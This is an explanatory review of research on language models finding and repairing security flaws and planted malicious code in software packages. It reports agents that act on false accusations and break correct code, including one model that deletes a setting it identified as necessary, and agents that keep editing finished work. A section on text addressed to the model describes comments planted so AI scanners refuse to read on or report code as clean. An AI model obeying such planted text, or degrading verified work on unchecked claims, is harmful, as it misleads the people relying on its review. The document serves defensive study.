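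The scores have changed since publication. Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write the security tests from the advisory, the old code and the developers' fix, and later found that five of the tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the developers' own. Correcting those tests raised each model's overall success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points and did not change the ranking. Four of the 20 vulnerabilities were not solved by any model in any version. The set leaves out fixes that involve compiled languages or major redesign, so it favours easy repairs.

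### Detecting first, then repairing

A pipeline can use one step to report the flaw and another to repair it. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) tested this on three versions of a course-management web application, one each in PHP, JavaScript and Python. The three versions failed 26 security tests in total. For each failed test, ChatGPT-5 or GLM-5 wrote a report on the flaw's cause and location, then a patch based on that report.

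In one pass, each model fixed 8 of the 26 targets without breaking a functional test. If the first patch failed, the model could try once more, which raised the totals to 17 for ChatGPT-5 and 20 for GLM-5. For the second attempt, the model also got the test result and any code that had been missing from the first, so it isn't clear which of these helped.

Every report contained a repair plan, but the plans were often for the wrong place. Cheng attributes 32 of the 36 failures after one pass to a patch in the wrong location, even though the prompt made the task easier by including the failing security test. When Cheng instead described the whole application and asked for likely vulnerabilities, ChatGPT-5 named at least nine of the ten categories in the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security risks, for every version of the application. Such a list will nearly always include the real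 flaw without helping anyone repair it.

The detector can matter more than the model doing the repair. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that scans code while a model is drafting it and inserts a warning when a security rule matches. They tested it with two small open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on tasks where the models tended to write vulnerable code. With the Semgrep scanner's official rules, 28% of Qwen's runs and 23% of Gemma's produced secure, working code. With rules written specifically for these tasks, the figures were 81% and 88%.

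The models and the form of the warnings were the same in both cases. Under the official rules, most of the programs that stayed insecure had never triggered a warning (180 of 222 for Qwen and 212 of 239 for Gemma). The better rules worked well only on the tasks they came from. When Han, Sun and colleagues derived rules from a random half of the tasks, the rules caught 97% of the flaws in that half and 7% of those in the other half. The models achieved the higher repair rates with a nearly perfect detector, which nobody has for new code.

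### False alarms in sound code

A model can catch every flaw by calling everything vulnerable, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on classifying 150 functions in C, Java and Python as vulnerable or benign. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the benign functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most flaws, 92%, but also flagged 43% of the benign functions. The researchers are promoting their own specialized model, for which they report a false alarm rate of 9.7%, so they benefit if the general models look bad.

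Models raise some false alarms because they misread how a program runs. According to *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), they often get the order of execution wrong in complicated code, and then report that dangerous input reaches a sensitive operation even though earlier code has made the input safe. Planted code poses a separate detection problem because its author may have disguised it.

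The wording of the request may also matter. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, argued that asking a model to explain and fix code makes it assume the code is defective. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, retested the idea in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models reviewed short Python and Java programs for ordinary bugs, not security flaws. They rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of the buggy ones.

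Many of the rejected programs had real defects that the benchmark's tests had missed. After Farrag corrected the labels, the false alarm rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. These are far better than the rates for security flaws above, but the tasks were much easier because each program was short and came with a written statement of what it should do, which code in a real project rarely has.

### Fixing what isn't broken

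A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, and if the model also edits the code, it can break a working function. Farrag ran 406 of the fixes that models proposed for programs labelled correct. Of these, 335 still passed the tests, 50 failed them and 21 didn't run, so 17.5% did harm. When programs that turned out to be defective were excluded, 29% of the fixes (35 of 121) did harm.

Being able to run code didn't stop the model from rejecting correct programs. Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, with permission to run Python. It caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. The agent used commands in 171 runs, and in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version, which can show that the rewrite works but not that the original was broken.

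Han, Sun and colleagues came closest to testing how models respond when told to remove a security flaw that isn't there. On 15 tasks where the models wrote secure code, they made the scanner raise false warnings. Some warnings flagged code that every correct answer needed, such as any call to a hashing library in a task that required hashing. When the warning arrived after the model had finished, with an instruction to fix the problem, Qwen's functional failures rose from 4 of 75 runs to 11, and Gemma's from 0 to 8. In a sample of these exchanges, the models accepted the false warning 75% of the time.

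Warnings that arrived while the model was still reasoning did less damage, adding at most three failures in 75 runs. In a sample of these runs, the models explicitly rejected the warning in 45% of cases and accepted it in another 38%, but only after checking the suggested fix against their plan. The researchers suggest that a model treats a warning in a new message as an order to follow, but can compare one that arrives during its reasoning with what it was trying to do. This explanation is plausible, though they tested only small models on a few tasks.

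Larger models also act on false accusations, at least outside vulnerability repair. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models complete or take over correct work, then blamed that work for a problem it hadn't caused. Under the Claude Code agent software, the share of runs in which a model damaged the work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax-M2.7. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly identified the setting as necessary for encrypted connections, but deleted it anyway.

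Mao and colleagues deliberately made this test hard by giving the agent no way to check the accusation. An agent can often check a developer's false report of a vulnerability more easily, for example by trying the attack. One simple remedy was a standing rule that the agent must have new evidence it can check before it undoes verified work. The rule cut the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13% for GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, tested in four kinds of agent software.

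Repeatedly asking a model to find and fix bugs can also break working code. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, did this with two older, small models on C++ programs, without showing them their earlier changes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one small edit at a time, each round broke a working program 29% of the time and repaired a broken one 6% of the time. Some runs repeatedly added and removed the same change. Newer agents show a milder form of this behavior. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that agents that had recognized their work as complete started editing again when prompted to continue.

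### An invented example

Here is an invented example of how the three tasks combine. Suppose a company runs a model over 1,000 functions, 50 of them flawed. The model finds 70% of the flaws and correctly repairs 60% of those. It also wrongly flags and edits 10% of the sound functions, and 5% of those edits break something.

| Step | Calculation | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 70% of 50 | 35 |
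| Flaws repaired correctly | 60% of 35 | 21 |
| Flaws found but badly repaired | 35 − 21 | 14 |
| Flaws missed | 50 − 35 | 15 |
| Sound functions edited | 10% of 950 | 95 |
| Sound functions broken | 5% of 95 | about 5 |

The model finds 35 of the 50 flaws and repairs 21 of them correctly. It repairs the other 14 badly and misses 15, which would remain even if it repaired every flaw it found. Its success rate falls from 60% on known flaws to 42%, because the rate for finding flaws (70%) is multiplied by the rate for repairing them (60%). Of the 130 functions it edits, 95 had nothing to fix, and it breaks about 5 of those.

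In general, let *N* be the number of functions, *p* the share that are flawed, *d* the share of flaws found, *r* the share of those repaired correctly, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the share of needless edits that break something. Then:

- correct repairs = *N* × *p* × *d* × *r*
- sound functions broken = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* × *b*

The balance depends heavily on *p*. If only 10 of the 1,000 functions were flawed, the same model would make about 4 correct repairs and still break about 5 sound functions. The balance also depends on *b*, and 5% may be optimistic. Farrag measured 17.5% on ordinary programs, and at that rate the model in the original example would break about 17 functions while correctly repairing 21. A broken function isn't necessarily as bad as an open vulnerability, so these counts alone aren't enough to decide whether to use the model.

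The worst case is a prompt that tells the model every function contains a flaw. If this led the model to edit all 1,000 functions, it would break about 48 sound ones. Even if it also located all 50 real flaws, it would repair only 30 of them.

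## Can a model recognise code that was planted on purpose?

Models are fairly good at recognising that software contains planted code. In studies from 2025 and 2026, LLM-based detectors caught between 73% and 98% of the malicious packages or files they managed to analyse. Models are much worse at identifying which parts are malicious, which they need to do to repair the code.

### How planted code differs from a mistake

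Programmers keep making the same mistakes, so a model can learn what accidental flaws tend to look like. But someone who plants code on purpose can make it resemble ordinary code.

*Shape-Shifting Malicious Code in Software Backdoors via Language Models* (Ebrahimi Fard, Weissberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to hide malicious code. Some attackers put a few harmful lines in a complicated or rarely read part of a program. In 2021, attackers added only 89 bytes of code to an upload script of the testing service Codecov. Others store the harmful part in data that looks innocent. The people behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, first persuaded its maintainers to let them contribute, then put the backdoor in binary test files.

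Planted code can also stay inactive until something triggers it. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes ethereim, a malicious package once available on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. During installation it checked whether the computer ran Windows. If so, it decrypted a hidden program, which downloaded more code from the internet. On a Linux test machine, it would have skipped these steps and continued installing.

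A harmless example shows why the code alone may not settle the matter. Suppose somebody adds this branch to the safe version of `read_report`, just before it opens the file:

```python
    if name == "2019/q5.txt":
        return b"No report for this quarter.\n"
```

A year has no fifth quarter, so no ordinary user asks for this file and functional tests are unlikely to try it. A fuzzer that generates random names would almost never produce this one. All the existing tests pass with the branch in place.

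The branch only returns a fixed sentence. A developer may have added it because an old web page links to a report that never existed, in which case deleting it causes a small regression. Or somebody may have added it to test whether reviewers notice odd additions. A model can recognise that the condition is strange, but the reason for it is in the project's history or known only to whoever added it. The condition would look the same if the second line did something harmful.

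### Is the package malicious?

In most of the research, a model judges a whole package or file. CHASE has the best results. One of its agents plans the investigation and gives tasks to two others, which decode hidden code and look up suspicious web addresses. The agents run on Qwen3 models small enough for a single graphics processor, because Toda and Mori judged commercial models too expensive for screening every upload.

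Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious and 2,500 benign PyPI packages. It flagged 492 of the malicious packages, or 98.4%, and ran out of time on the other eight. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 2,475 benign packages it finished. When they reran the packages that had timed out, CHASE classified them all correctly within three tries.

In both false alarms, the model labelled insecure code as malicious. In Toda and Mori's example, a package set its version number by executing another file, which is an outdated and risky practice but not an attack.

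Other systems show the model less code. *Slicing* starts from a risky operation, such as running a system command or sending data over the network, and keeps only the code that can affect it. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, applied this to npm, the main registry for JavaScript. They kept only the paths that data takes from a sensitive source, such as a computer's stored settings, to a risky operation. This cut the average package from 162,920 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) to 403.

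With these slices, the small model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B caught 72.9% of malicious packages, compared with 55.5% when it received the full code in 500-token pieces. However, the slicer produced no slices for 44% of the malicious packages, often because the packages built or disguised their code in ways it couldn't trace. Nguyen and colleagues left those packages out of the test. Counting them as misses would lower the recall (the share of malicious packages caught) to about 41%.

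*MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a broader kind of slicing that follows function calls and conditions as well as data. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the system caught 96.9% of malicious Python packages and 88.9% of malicious JavaScript packages. It caught between 87% and 91% of the malicious samples in Go, Java and PHP, though each of those tests had fewer than 150 malicious samples.

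Showing the model less code helps only up to a point. In a separate test on 500 samples, MalTotal caught 93.2% of the malicious ones when the slices contained whole functions, but 84.2% when they contained only the relevant lines. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model needs the surrounding loops, variables and comments to understand what those lines are for.

The fourth system, presented in *CASHEWS* by Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026), prepares JavaScript files for any detector. To measure how well detectors work without it, they first gave GPT-5.6 Luna a single prompt asking how malicious a file was, from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.5 or more as detections. On 4,884 npm files, half of them malicious, the model missed 7.3% of the malicious files and raised almost no false alarms.

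| System | Model | Test set | Malicious code caught | Benign code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE | Qwen3 agents | 3,000 PyPI packages | 98.4% | 0.08% |
| MalTotal | DeepSeek-V3 | 6,444 PyPI packages | 96.9% | about 4% |
| MalTotal | DeepSeek-V3 | 9,545 npm packages | 88.9% | about 4% |
| Data-flow slicing | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 2,537 npm packages with usable slices | 72.9% | about 4% |
| Single prompt, no preparation | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,884 npm files | 92.7% | 0.0% |

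The three figures of about 4% follow from the researchers' reported precision and recall. Malicious packages are so rare that a detector which wrongly flags 4% of benign packages would raise more false alarms than correct ones. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) estimate in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* that PyPI has about 73 benign packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, 7,400 packages would include 100 malicious ones. A detector with MalTotal's Python rates would catch 97 of them and wrongly flag about 310 benign ones, while one with CHASE's rates would catch 98 and wrongly flag about 6.

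Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they ran MalTotal on 120,000 suspiciously popular GitHub repositories and it flagged 1,553. Human reviewers confirmed 564 as malicious and set aside 487 that were openly labelled as security research, penetration testing or malware collections. The other 502 were false alarms, mostly tools for remote administration or system monitoring. These tools do much the same things as malware, but with the owner's consent, which isn't visible in the code.

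Some of the malicious packages are public and may have been in the models' training data. To check this, Zhao and colleagues collected 260 malicious packages released after January 2025, when DeepSeek-V3 was already out. Recall fell from 96.9% to 92.6% for Python and rose from 88.9% to 92.5% for JavaScript. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the result.

### Which lines are malicious?

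A verdict can rest on one suspicious sign. Removing planted code usually means finding all the malicious lines and leaving the others alone.

In June 2026, attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, an npm package with over 100,000 downloads a week, and hid their code in a list of more than 1.3 million numbers. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues point out that a scanner could flag this file without decoding the list, because such heavy disguise is itself suspicious. Learning what the hidden code does still requires decoding it.

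The difference also matters because many malicious packages have no useful part to save, so users can delete them. But when attackers add code to a real package, as they did with the popular Python package litellm in March 2026, its users want the original functions back.

Ryan and colleagues compared the two tasks using 13 models, mostly small open ones, with GPT-4.1 as the only commercial model. They tested the package verdict on a sample of 103 files, only 10 of them malicious. GPT-4.1 was almost perfect. The weaker models caught most of the malicious files but often flagged benign ones, and the results varied a lot with the wording of the prompt.

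For the second task, Ryan and colleagues used 370 malicious packages from *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), a dataset in which researchers labelled individual statements using 47 types of malicious sign. A typical package contained eight or nine types. The models had to name the types present in each file. Ryan's team scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of signs found with the share of reported signs that were actually present, and runs from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.69 for naming the broad category and 0.48 for naming the specific type.

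The model named at least one type correctly in 92% of responses, but it named exactly the right set of types in only 135 of 50,892 responses (0.3%). Someone who deleted only what the model had reported would nearly always miss some of the planted code or remove harmless code.

The models were best at spotting signs with a recognisable form, such as commands sent to the operating system, of which they missed 29%. They missed 77% of the conditional triggers, 81% of the places where the code silently ignored errors, and 88% of the innocent features that attackers had added as decoys. Attackers ignore errors so that a failed attack goes unnoticed, but careless programmers do it too.

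These scores don't directly measure how well a model could mark lines for deletion. Some of the signs, such as a suspicious author name, don't need to be deleted, so missing them does no harm to a repair. But a model also got credit for naming the right type of sign even if it based its answer on the wrong line. The strongest models of late 2026 might do much better. One system, Lexo, avoids marking lines by writing a replacement for the whole component.

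### Long files

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, often between 200,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. A detector has to split, shorten or skip any file longer than that. JavaScript developers often combine their own code and all the libraries it uses into one file, so a few malicious lines can sit among megabytes of harmless code.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues examined the 512 files in their collection that were longer than 25,000 tokens. Without preparation, GPT-5.6 Luna could read only 70% of them, and it missed 34.9% of the malicious ones. The second figure counts every unread file as one the model called benign, because nobody could check them all by hand on a registry the size of npm.

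To shorten such files, CASHEWS decodes disguised code, separates bundled libraries, drops code that can't affect a risky operation, and abbreviates very long names and strings. If the result is still too long, it sends the model only the three most suspicious parts. This let GPT-5.6 Luna scan every file and cut its misses to 19.3%, with no false alarms. Some of the remaining misses occurred because the malicious code was in parts CASHEWS had not selected.

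On the full collection, where most files are short, the same preparation raised the miss rate from 7.3% to 8.0%, so it seems worth using only on long files. Socket, which sells a package scanner, funded the work.

### Disguised code

*Obfuscation* means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is hard to read, which can hide an attack from a model. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged that an obfuscated package was probably a legitimate library for Google Ads. After CASHEWS decoded the text, the model identified a function that sent licence credentials and system information to an outside address.

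Obfuscation can also make harmless code look malicious, since some companies obfuscate their code to protect their products. A model flagged the benign package @kittycad/lib only because it contained an encoded block of code.

Defenders mostly respond to disguised code by decoding it before the model judges it, and they repeat this when one layer hides another. If decoding requires running part of the program, they run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage. In CHASE, a separate agent with its own tools does the decoding. Decoders only work on the methods they were built to handle, so some files stay unreadable.

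### Text addressed to the model

Code contains text that has no effect when the program runs, such as comments. A model also reads this text and may treat it as instructions. Attackers can exploit this through *prompt injection*, which means inserting instructions for a model in the material it is supposed to analyse.

WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a malicious script that researchers at the security company ESET found in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read further. Other malicious packages have included instructions for the scanner to report them as clean. Both try to exploit the fact that today's models cannot reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from content they should only examine.

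One defence is to warn the model that contributors' descriptions of their changes may be unreliable. The review tool PR-Agent does this but leaves the descriptions in the prompt, according to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026).

A stricter defence is to remove the text before the model reads the code. CASHEWS strips out all comments and shortens long strings. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removes or neutralises only the comments, strings and names that look like attempts to influence the model. It averaged an F1 of 0.80 across six kinds of attack, so it still makes a fair number of mistakes.

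Removing comments and descriptions often removes the explanation of what the code is supposed to do. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* suggests hiding a contributor's description while the model judges whether the code is secure, then showing it when the model checks whether the code does what the contributor intended. Repair requires both judgements. It also changes the original file, so a tool that detects planted code in a copy without the text must trace each finding back to the original.

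### Outside the function

A model can't recognise malicious code that it isn't shown. MalTotal missed packages whose own code was clean but which depended on a malicious package. It also missed one that launched a separate script containing the attack. CHASE reads only the files that run when a user installs or imports a package, along with the files they import. An earlier study that Toda and Mori cite found that 12.4% of malicious packages start their attack in some other way.

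Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues showed in 2026 that malicious content can also sit in normal-looking documentation and configuration scripts. The content does nothing until code elsewhere in the project uses it, but that code can be very short. A model that sees one function might find only an instruction to read a file, which is what `read_report` does anyway.

The researchers showed sets of three files to 28 people, all of whom had or were studying for a degree related to computer science, and asked which file didn't belong. Participants picked the altered file 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They did better on guides for new contributors, where the altered files were unusually long.

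Software for detecting AI-written text didn't solve the problem either. The best tool caught 31% of the altered scripts at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of normal files. Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues conclude that projects should pay more attention to who contributes, not only to what they contribute, but concede that this is hard for open-source projects with few resources.

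## Can a model cut out planted code and keep the rest working?

A model can sometimes cut planted code out of a small component and leave the rest working, but direct evidence is scarce. The closest test is in *Lexo* (Lamprou, Dai and colleagues, 2025), where researchers gave GPT-5 mini the source code of small malicious packages and asked for clean versions. The model cleaned the simplest packages but left the malicious code in several others.

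They also built Lexo, a system that replaces a component instead of searching it for malicious lines. It records what the component returns for a range of inputs, then has a model write a new component that returns the same results. This removes a lot of planted code, along with any legitimate behaviour that the recorded inputs didn't trigger.

(Some papers describe removing "backdoors" from a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. That is a separate problem from removing malicious source code.)

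### Asking for a clean version

The researchers described the code to GPT-5 mini as a "potentially malicious function" and told it to "remove any security vulnerabilities without compromising the functionality of the code". The prompt listed three steps: find suspicious snippets or vulnerabilities, change the code to remove them, and return the result. The researchers judged the answers by running the developers' own tests, reading the code, and scanning it for sensitive calls, such as those that start other programs.

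Some of the ten packages in the study come from real attacks. Release 0.0.7 of strong_password, a Ruby package, had a backdoor that let an attacker run code, and a compromised release of the Python package ctx stole environment variables (settings that a program reads from the system it runs on, often including passwords). The researchers made others themselves. Two of the ten, left-pad and a character counter, contain no planted code. Left-pad broke many projects in 2016 when its author withdrew it, and the character counter has a buffer overflow modelled on one in Firefox's graphics library.

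For the simple text utilities left-pad, trim and string-compare, GPT-5 mini copied the legitimate code and left out anything malicious, and the results passed the developers' tests.

String-compare is the most informative of the three. The malicious version is in a login module and opens the server's file system when it receives the string `gbabWhaRQ`. The string is visible in the source, so the task is much easier for a model that reads the code than for one that can only run it.

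GPT-5 mini did worse on `pad`, which adds spaces to text but also downloads code from a server and runs it. The model kept the download. Lamprou and colleagues explain that fetching something from a web address is a common operation, and nothing in the source marked the downloaded code as malicious. A human reviewer might still have questioned why a function that adds spaces needs internet access. The model also failed on packages that implement their main functions in a compiled module, because it could read only the JavaScript wrapper.

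The model also missed malicious code that had been disguised. The researchers used Mixtral, an older open model, to rewrite two malicious packages. One was leetlog, which prints coloured text and also gives the attacker remote access to the computer. The other was a version of left-pad that reads a file and prints its contents when an environment variable marks the computer as a production machine. Mixtral added error handling and safety checks without changing the malicious behaviour, and repeated this until the model under attack no longer recognised the code as malicious. Because the rewriting continued until it succeeded, the test doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that an attacker can produce such disguises easily.

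Another example is event-stream, a JavaScript library with over three million weekly downloads. In 2018 it acquired a malicious dependency called flatmap-stream, which stole Bitcoin wallet credentials. The code acted only inside the Copay wallet, on certain platforms, when the wallet was connected to the live Bitcoin network. GPT-4o removed the malicious part. But when the researchers added safety checks and renamed the payload `util.is`, GPT-4o copied the payload into its supposedly clean version.

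In all these failures, the malicious code survived. The researchers don't describe a case where the single prompt broke a component. That may be because the components were small and the attack was usually separate from the useful code, so copying everything that looked normal worked well. Ryan and colleagues' results suggest that a model would do worse where malicious and useful lines are mixed.

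The paper calls GPT-5 mini state of the art, but even in 2025 it was the small version of GPT-5. A current model would probably flag the download in `pad`, but it still couldn't read a compiled module without further tools. Nobody seems to have published the same test with the strongest models of late 2026.

### Rebuilding from behaviour

Lexo relies on the attacker's need to stay unnoticed. If planted code broke the component, users would complain, so a stealthy attack leaves the advertised behaviour intact. Lexo tries to capture that behaviour and nothing else. It handles one function at a time:

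1. A model reads the function's source and proposes inputs, both ordinary and unusual.
2. Lexo runs the original function on these inputs in an isolated environment. It records what each call returns, or the type and message of any error.
3. Lexo measures *coverage*, the share of the code that ran. If this is below 100%, it asks the model for more inputs. After three rounds it continues with what it has, because planted code may never run.
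4. A separate model instance receives the input-output pairs, without the source, and describes in plain language an algorithm that would produce them.
5. A model turns the pairs, the description and the component's published name into code.
6. Lexo runs the new code on every recorded input. If an output differs, it sends the failed examples back to the model. After three unsuccessful revisions, it discards the code and warns the user.
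7. Lexo runs the original developers' tests and reports an error unless all of them pass.

For flatmap-stream, the first three steps produced 13 pairs and 74% coverage. The malicious code was in the part that never ran. The new version matched all 13 pairs and passed all five tests in event-stream's test suite. The process took just over ten minutes and cost about 10 cents.

The method's security depends on keeping steps 3 and 4 separate. The models that write the new component are never given the old one, so they can't copy a payload from it or be misled by disguised code. Lexo also strips comments from the proposed inputs, in case the first model described the malicious behaviour in them.

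Lexo still passes some information from the original component to the model, including its error messages and its name. An attacker could in principle use an error message to give the model instructions. A model given the name left-pad may use what it learned about the package in training to fill in behaviour missing from the recorded input-output pairs. This would help keep a well-known package working, but it wouldn't help with a company's private code, so results on public packages may look better than they would elsewhere.

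### How many components still work

Lexo rebuilt the attack packages without their malicious behaviour. To find out how often rebuilding breaks a component, Lamprou and colleagues also ran Lexo on 147 harmless ones. It rebuilt 86 of them (59%) correctly, judged by the developers' tests and by manual inspection. For the other 61, it reported that it couldn't produce a replacement.

In 18 of those 61 cases, the new code matched every recorded pair but failed the developers' tests. So about one in six of the 104 rebuilt components that matched all their pairs was wrong, and developers without good tests would have had no warning.

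An earlier version of the paper tested three older models on 155 components, which averaged 32 lines of code:

| Model | Components | Rebuilt correctly | Matched all pairs, failed developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 155 | 14 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 155 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 155 | 72 | 14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 147 | 86 | 18 |

Stronger models rebuilt more components, though the last row uses a different set. The number of wrong versions that matched every pair didn't fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. This makes sense, because a better model can fit the pairs more often but can't determine what they leave out.

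Lexo did poorly on complicated text processing, harder mathematics, and functions that take other functions as input. It often missed edge cases that experienced JavaScript programmers know about. Vasilakis and Benetopoulos (2021) presented Lexo's predecessor, Harp, in *Supply-Chain Vulnerability Elimination via Active Learning and Regeneration*. Harp searches for programs in a small language designed for text and stream processing. It rebuilt 14 of the 17 components in its own benchmark, while Lexo rebuilt 5.

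With GPT-5 mini, rebuilding a component took 11 to 64 minutes, with an average of 31, and cost less than 10 cents on average. The new components ran about as fast as the originals and were at most 17% slower.

A rebuild can also introduce a new flaw. In the earlier tests, the new version of a component called decamelize went into an infinite loop when it received an empty string. Anyone able to send an empty string to a program using the component could have made that program hang.

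### The rare-branch problem

Recorded pairs say nothing about inputs that nobody tried. Lexo benefits from this when the missing behaviour is malicious, and suffers from it when the missing behaviour is legitimate. Here is an invented function that calculates a shipping fee:

```python
def shipping_fee(weight, country):
    if country == "IS" and weight > 30:
        return 95
    if country == "MT" and weight == 13:
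        return 0
    return 5 + 2 * weight
```

Most customers pay 5 plus 2 per kilogram. The flat charge of 95 for parcels over 30 kg to Iceland is a real carrier rule. The rule that makes a 13 kg parcel to Malta free is planted code that lets its author ship goods without paying.

Suppose the recorded pairs cover four orders: 1 kg to Germany (7), 10 kg to France (25), 2 kg to Iceland (9) and 40 kg to Germany (85). The simplest function that fits all four is `return 5 + 2 * weight`. Now suppose somebody adds two more pairs, so that every line of the original runs at least once.

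| Order | Original | Rebuilt from four pairs | Rebuilt from six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg to France | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 kg to Iceland | 95 | **85** | 95 |
| 13 kg to Malta | 0 | 31 | **0** |

With four pairs, the planted code is gone, but the shop undercharges for heavy parcels to Iceland. Using six pairs corrects the Icelandic fee for 40 kg but also brings back the planted code. The two special cases look alike in the data, so better sampling restores both. Even the six pairs do not determine the weight at which the Icelandic rule starts, because they include a 2 kg parcel and a 40 kg one but nothing in between.

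Lexo's first model reads the source, so it would probably find both branches here. Without the source, rare cases are easy to miss. If a legitimate rule applies to one order in 100, there is about an 88% chance (0.99¹³) that none of 13 randomly chosen orders will trigger it.

Some branches are hard to reach even with the source, because they depend on more than the function's inputs. Many triggers work this way, but legitimate code can too, for example when it applies a new tax rate from next January. Coverage shows which lines didn't run, but not whether anybody needs them.

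The developers' tests in step 7 are the main protection for rare legitimate branches, but they protect only the branches they cover. Losing an untested branch can create a security problem, because many of these branches reject dangerous input. To reduce this risk, Lexo keeps pairs in which the original function raised an error, so that the new version will refuse the same inputs.

### Side effects, memory and malicious answers

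Planted code usually does its damage through *side effects*, meaning anything a function does besides returning a value, such as changing a file or sending data over the network. Lexo doesn't record these. If the shipping function sent the company's keys to an attacker and then returned the correct fee, the input-output pair would record only the fee as output. The rebuilt version would therefore leave out the malicious part, even if one of the inputs had triggered it. String-compare poses little difficulty for Lexo for the same reason. The first model could copy the secret string from the source and trigger the attack, but access to the file system doesn't show up in an input-output pair.

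Legitimate side effects disappear in the same way. Lexo is therefore meant for *pure functions*, which do nothing except return a result that depends only on their inputs. It is not meant for functions like `read_report`, whose result depends on what is on the disk.

Lexo has an optional setting that rejects any component that appears to use environment variables, the clock, files or the network. This prevents Lexo from silently dropping a feature, but planted code tends to use these same things, so the setting would also exclude many of the packages that most need cleaning. With the setting off, Lexo can rebuild those packages, but the user has to make sure that none of the lost side effects mattered.

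Functions whose output depends on earlier calls cause a different problem. For example, a login function might lock an account after five wrong passwords. If Lexo tries each input once, it records only "wrong password", and the rebuilt version lets an attacker keep guessing. If it enters the same wrong password six times, it records two different outputs for the same input, and no pure function can match both. Planted code can also depend on earlier calls, for example by staying inactive until the hundredth.

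To rebuild such code, the system has to record sequences of calls. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild electronic circuits from experiments, gives the example of an image decoder. A rebuilt decoder may work on an uninterrupted stream of data but fail if a reset arrives halfway through. An engineer can easily compare the outputs of the original and rebuilt circuits, but choosing which sequences to try is much harder.

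Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge that Lexo offers no protection when the malicious behaviour is the returned value. Suppose string-compare had returned "equal" whenever it received `gbabWhaRQ`, making the string a master password. If the first model had included that string among its inputs, Lexo would have recorded the result and required the new version to reproduce it. The developers' tests would also pass, since none of them uses the string.

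A single prompt might do better here, because a model reading the source can see a strange string next to a strange result. It does worse when the attack is disguised or compiled, which affects Lexo much less. Running both and comparing their outputs could expose some of each method's failures, though neither would catch a well-disguised attack on the returned value.

The same limit applies to accidental vulnerabilities. Lexo removed the buffer overflow from the character counter because it rewrote the component in JavaScript, which checks memory access automatically. But a function that returns an unsafe file path would still return it if the recorded pairs included that path.

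### Larger components

Most later work on rebuilding software has had other aims. In *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, Singla and Davis (2026) used an agent running Claude Opus to replace outside packages with local code that did only what each project needed. They tried this with nine popular JavaScript packages, each in 20 projects. In 166 of the 180 cases, every check that passed before the change still passed afterwards.

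They also report that 99.8% of all individual checks still passed, but this figure is less informative because the checks cover whole projects, and many probably never use the replaced package. The failures involved unusual cases, such as the rules for comparing pre-release version numbers.

One replacement was for nanoid, which generates random identifiers. The agent correctly used a secure source of random numbers, but the projects' tests would probably have passed with a predictable one too, because guessable identifiers look much like secure ones.

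Singla and Davis didn't test malicious packages. Unlike Lexo, their procedure doesn't separate the agent from the original source, so the agent could copy planted code into the replacement. But a replacement limited to what one project uses leaves less room for hidden code. The replacements exposed 93% fewer functions and other items to outside code than the original packages did.

Rebuilding a whole program is much harder. For *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 compiled programs and their documentation, without the source, and asked them to write new versions that behaved the same. The programs ranged from small command-line tools to the SQLite database. In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores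 are out of date.

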